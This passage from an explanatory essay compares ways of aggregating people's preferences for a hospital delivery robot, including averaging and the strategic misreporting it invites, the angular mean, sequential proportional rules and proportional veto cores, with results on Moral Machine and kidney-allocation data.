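Porters who understand the procedure may misreport their weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that makes the average equal to the majority's true priorities. In the perpendicular example, the 14 would report a weight of 0.90 for T and −0.43 for Q, falsely implying that they want patients disturbed. The average weight of Q is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or zero, and the robot ignores noise.

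The six can't undo this, because a 30% minority can turn the average at most 25.4° away from whatever the majority reports, and the 14 have already exaggerated by that much. Neither group can now do better by changing its report, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, one exists if the groups' true arrows are less than 154.6° apart. At larger angles, one group always has a reason to change its report, so the robot's weights would depend on when the hospital stopped asking.

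The groups don't have to conspire, according to an informal argument in the same paper. Each person only needs to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website probably wouldn't know this, but 20 porters who watch the robot every night could work it out. The hospital could defend itself by refusing negative weights. In this example, the majority could then do no better than report its true weights, and the six would keep their 26%.

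### Medians, lotteries and the angular mean

The coordinate-wise median is harder to manipulate than an average because it takes the middle value of each weight separately, so no single person can gain by exaggerating. It would also ignore the five porters who object to foreigners, since the middle weight for nationality is zero. But it would likewise ignore the six porters who put Q first. When there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median equals the majority's weights, and Feffer and colleagues concede that this might be worse for the minority than averaging.

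A random dictator rule picks one person by lot and follows that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying about their weights, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle between its weights and the majority's. If the hospital drew once and kept the result, the six porters in the minority would get everything or nothing. A new draw each night would give them about three nights in ten. Economists have found the rule unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn. People may also trust a colleague's judgment more than a stranger's, which would make the lottery easier to defend among porters than among 1.3 million website visitors. But the five porters who would disturb foreigners would still control one night in 20.

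Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a fixed set of weights that gives minorities their share without a lottery. The ordinary average minimises the squared straight-line distances to everyone's arrows. Their angular mean minimises the squared angles instead. With two groups it minimises

0.7 × φ² + 0.3 × (β − φ)²

and setting the slope to zero gives φ = 0.3 × β. The minority therefore wins exactly 30% of disputes at every angle. For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that each group agrees with the angular mean on at least its population share of all choices, under the same assumption about evenly spread differences. This is a weaker promise than a share of disputes. Two perpendicular groups agree on half of all choices anyway, so a 30% minority could have its due without winning a single dispute.

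When two groups are exactly opposed, the angular mean lies 54° from the majority's arrow and puts its largest weight on something neither group cares about, such as the colour of the floor. The robot would then settle some disputes by floor colour, and the minority gets its 30% only because floor colour works like a coin toss. The angular mean doesn't stop exaggeration either. In the perpendicular case, a majority that reported an arrow 38.6° beyond its true one would again get exactly what it wanted, unless the hospital refused negative weights.

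In real data the choice of mean has mattered little so far. Baharav and colleagues found that the weight vectors from the Moral Machine were 20.7° apart on average, and the ordinary and angular means differed by 0.03°. In the food-donation and kidney data, people's vectors were about 60° apart, and the two means differed by about one degree. The rules gave clearly different results only after the researchers selected voters and features with strong disagreement.

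### Taking turns

Fixed weights do not adjust for who lost earlier decisions. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch of decisions, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules under which voters mark the options they approve in each round, and the rule picks one option based partly on earlier rounds.

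Suppose the hospital faces the same conflict between T and Q on ten nights. A rule called Sequential Phragmén gives each decision a load of 1, spreads that load over the people who approve the decision, and picks whichever option keeps the highest load on any person as low as possible. On the first night, keeping T would give 14 porters a load of 0.07 each, while keeping Q would give six porters 0.17 each, so T wins. On the second night, T would raise its supporters' loads to 0.14, still below 0.17, so T wins again. On the third night, T would raise them to 0.21, so Q wins. Over the ten nights, T wins seven times and Q three times.

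The Method of Equal Shares reaches the same seven-to-three split in a different order. Each of the 20 porters starts with a budget of 1, so each of the ten nightly decisions costs 2. The rule picks the option that costs each supporter least. T wins the first seven nights at about 0.14 per supporter, which uses up its supporters' budgets. The six porters who put Q first get the last three nights, so any of them who left after a week would have won nothing.

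Proportional Approval Voting chooses the decisions for all ten nights together. Someone who approves three of the decisions adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 to the total, and the set with the highest total wins. An eighth night for T would add 1/8 for each of its 14 supporters, or 1.75, and remove 1/3 for each of the other six people, or 2. This rule therefore also gives T seven nights.

The rules come with weaker or stronger guarantees. Under the weaker kind, if 30% of the voters can agree on an option every time, at least 30% of the decisions, rounded down, must each be approved by at least one of them. Two voters who are jointly due four decisions could get two that only one of them approves and two that only the other approves. The stronger kind requires at least one of the two to approve four decisions.

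| Rule | What it must know in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Weaker kind, also for groups that agree only some of the time |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | Stronger kind, only for groups that agree every time |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every option and every vote | Stronger kind, also for groups that agree only some of the time |

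Because a hospital doesn't know next month's conflicts, it can use only the first two rules. The guarantees also count undisputed decisions. Suppose that all 20 porters want the same route every other night, and that they split 14 to six on the nights between. Each time the six lose, they have lower loads than the others, but the next undisputed decision makes all the loads equal again. Under Sequential Phragmén, the majority's route, T, then wins every dispute. The guarantee is still met, because the six approve half of all decisions, which is more than their 30% share. The hospital can avoid this by running the rule only on disputed nights.

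The six could also win the dispute on the fourth night by approving nothing on the undisputed nights. The robot would take the same route on those nights anyway, and their loads would stay at zero. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule of this kind can prevent such tactics. Porters may also abstain honestly, because they don't much mind tonight's outcome and want to save their turn for a night that matters to them.

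### Turns for 197 countries

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data. Individual visitors had answered too few dilemmas to fit an accurate model for each person, so the researchers fitted one Plackett-Luce model to each of 197 countries and treated the models as voters. In each of 100 rounds, they counted each model's top-ranked outcome, out of 100 possible outcomes, as the one it approved. They chose outcomes that the models ranked very differently, because countries' preferences were mostly the same on random ones.

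A single model, trained for comparison on equal numbers of answers from every country, made the same choice as a plain count of approvals in 84% of rounds, so it did not blend the countries' views in proportion. The turn-taking rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the less satisfied countries better off. This is good evidence that pooling favours the larger bloc when countries disagree, but weak evidence about how often they disagree.

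The test gives little information about minorities within a country. Each country's model pools its respondents, so if a fifth of Germans had an unusual ranking, that ranking would be lost before the voting started. Every country also counts equally, whatever its population. Data from real elections avoid the first problem because they contain individual ballots. On ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting would have made voters' satisfaction more equal than the actual results did, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

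### The patient on the wrong night

Splitting the nights seven to three may be fair to the porters who vote, but it doesn't make up for the delays to patients. If the robot takes the long route on the third night because it is Q's turn, a patient waits for a painkiller. That patient gains nothing from the two punctual nights before and may have gone home by the fourth. The problem is worse for driverless cars, since a pedestrian who dies because it was another country's turn can't benefit from later turns.

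Like a maximal lottery, turn-taking can treat two identical nights differently, and the nurse would have to explain the decision to the patient by saying that some porters had lost twice. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some issues may matter more than others to a minority, and suggest weighting rounds by importance. That would help if the weights reflected the stakes for patients as well as voters.

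The objection is weaker when the same people live with every decision and no single decision does lasting harm. For example, if long-stay patients vote on when their ward dims its lights, the voters are also the people affected, and a patient who loses one vote can win a later one. The food donations in Pittsburgh come close to this, because a pantry that misses one delivery can receive the next.

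Turn-taking also gives a group its share of nights whether or not its ranking is sound. If the six put Q first because they wrongly believe that the medicines can wait, they still get three nights in ten, and on those nights their mistaken ranking alone determines the route. Under averaging, the same mistake would shift the weights slightly every night but would change the route only when the short route was very loud.

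### Blocking the worst options

A minority may care less about getting its favourite than about avoiding what it finds intolerable. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a group should be able to exclude options in proportion to its size. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) restate his rule in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*. A group blocks an option if that option and all those that at least one member ranks below it make up a smaller share of all options than the group does of all voters. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core, which Moulin proved always contains at least one option.

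In the earlier Condorcet cycle, 40 porters ranked the norms T > Q > D, 35 ranked them Q > D > T, and 25 ranked them D > T > Q. With three norms, a group can block its last choice if it makes up more than a third of the porters. The 35 therefore block T and the 40 block D. The 25 who rank Q last are too few to block it, so Q remains. The Kemeny rule and Ranked Pairs both put T first, although 35 porters rank it last.

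The robot has to rank all three norms, so none can be kept out of every place. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore give a group less power to block norms further down the ranking. For second place out of three, a group counts for two thirds of its size, so the 35 porters count as 23% and can no longer keep T out. With Q first, the rule allows the other two norms in either order.

Other researchers have applied Moulin's idea to practical problems, including siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026). *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies it to statements that a language model drafts for a group, so that minorities can avoid the wordings they disagree with most.

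### Adding approval to the veto

Moulin's rule always leaves at least one option, even if nobody finds it acceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look instead for the set of options that a society consents to, which may be empty. Voters rank the options and also say which ones they approve. Under the disapproval veto core, a group blocks an option if both of these conditions hold:

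- Every member disapproves of it.
- The options that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − s/n of all options, where s is the size of the group and n the number of voters.

Suppose the 14 porters rank four routes by speed as short, side, back, long, and the six rank them in reverse. The six can block a route they all disapprove of if they agree that more than 70% of the routes are better. They prefer three of the four routes, or 75%, to the short one, so they can block it. The 14 need to agree that only more than 30% are better, so they can block the long and back routes. If every porter disapproves only of their last choice, the six block the short route, the 14 block the long one, and all 20 accept the side and back routes.

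But if every porter approves only their favourite, the side route alone survives, and nobody approves of it. The approval-weighted veto core addresses this by comparing the group with the people who approve the option, not with all voters. A group blocks an option if every member disapproves and

s / (number who approve) > 1 − (share of options that every member prefers)

An option that nobody approves fails automatically. Any option with more opponents than supporters also fails, because the left side is then above 1. In the example where everyone approves only their favourite, no route passes, so the robot has to ask a nurse.

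The change also gives minorities somewhat more power. When all the other voters approve an option, a group of size s can exclude a share s/(n − s) of the options. For the six porters, this raises the share from 30% to 43%, but for one voter in 20 it raises it only from 5% to 5.3%. With three routes, the six could block the worst one under the weighted rule but not under the unweighted one. With two routes, a minority can't block either under the unweighted rule, and under the weighted rule it needs more than a third of the voters if everyone else approves the option. The conflicts in the hospital's log all had two routes and the six are only 30% of the porters, so neither veto would have helped them.

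A veto over a share of the options also depends on who writes the list. Adding a second quiet route to a list of three would let the six block the short route under the unweighted rule, even though the short route itself would be unchanged. The hospital had the same problem when a committee split D into two norms, which changed the Borda count.

### Vetoes over driving policies

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on models of 137 countries fitted to Moral Machine answers. Every election offered 100 random policies, each a set of values for 24 moral features. In half of the 60 elections, each country approved the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that it ranked highest. In the other half, each country approved the policies that matched its choices on more than half of the dilemmas about which it had a strong opinion.

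In all 60 elections, the disapproval veto core accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the countries approved. In the typical election, its least popular accepted policy had 28% approval. The approval-weighted version, by design, never accepted a policy without majority support, and its least popular accepted policy typically had 61% approval. The result therefore mainly confirms that the unweighted rule often accepts policies without majority support in practice.

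The experiment is a poor test of minority protection. A rule that accepted every policy with majority approval never accepted one that a minority was entitled to block, and every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. With so much agreement, almost any rule appears to treat minorities well, as happened when Baharav and colleagues compared the two means.

The kidney data, in which 301 individual people voted on 100 hypothetical patients, were more revealing. In 37 of the 60 elections, the majority rule accepted a patient whom some group was entitled to block. The two veto rules are designed never to do this. Dong and colleagues assume that everyone votes truthfully, and leave open how well the rules would hold up if voters exaggerated.

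### When the minority is wrong

A veto limits the damage a bad ranking can do, because a group can only remove options, not impose one. If the six porters wrongly think the medicines can wait, they can remove the loudest of four routes, but they can't send the robot the long way round. Unlike a turn, a veto applies before anyone comes to harm, so it can protect a patient tonight, but only if enough voters share that patient's concern. One patient among 100 voters could block at most the worst 1% of the options.

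Dong and colleagues also require a rule to identify the group whose veto caused each exclusion, so the hospital could ask the six why they blocked the short route. If the reason was a mistake about medicines, a pharmacist could correct it and the hospital could vote again. Averaged weights don't show whom to ask, because everybody contributed to every number.

After their interviews about kidney patients, Keswani and colleagues warn that a combined model can't represent people whose individual models are inaccurate. For example, a porter who follows a threshold may appear in the fitted weights as someone who cares little about quiet, and turn-taking or a veto would then protect a ranking the porter doesn't hold. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a policy until it reaches agreement. Feffer and colleagues also argue that better voting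 rules can't replace debate between people whose values conflict.

An abhorrent ranking is harder to deal with, since its holders may have no factual mistake to correct. In the kidney test, the options were people. If a large enough group ranked everyone with a past violent crime at the bottom, it could exclude those patients, who have no vote, from consideration, and under the rule this would count as protecting a minority. The hospital could let groups veto policies but never individuals, and rule out some grounds for a veto in advance, much as the German ethics commission said that cars should ignore personal features such as age.
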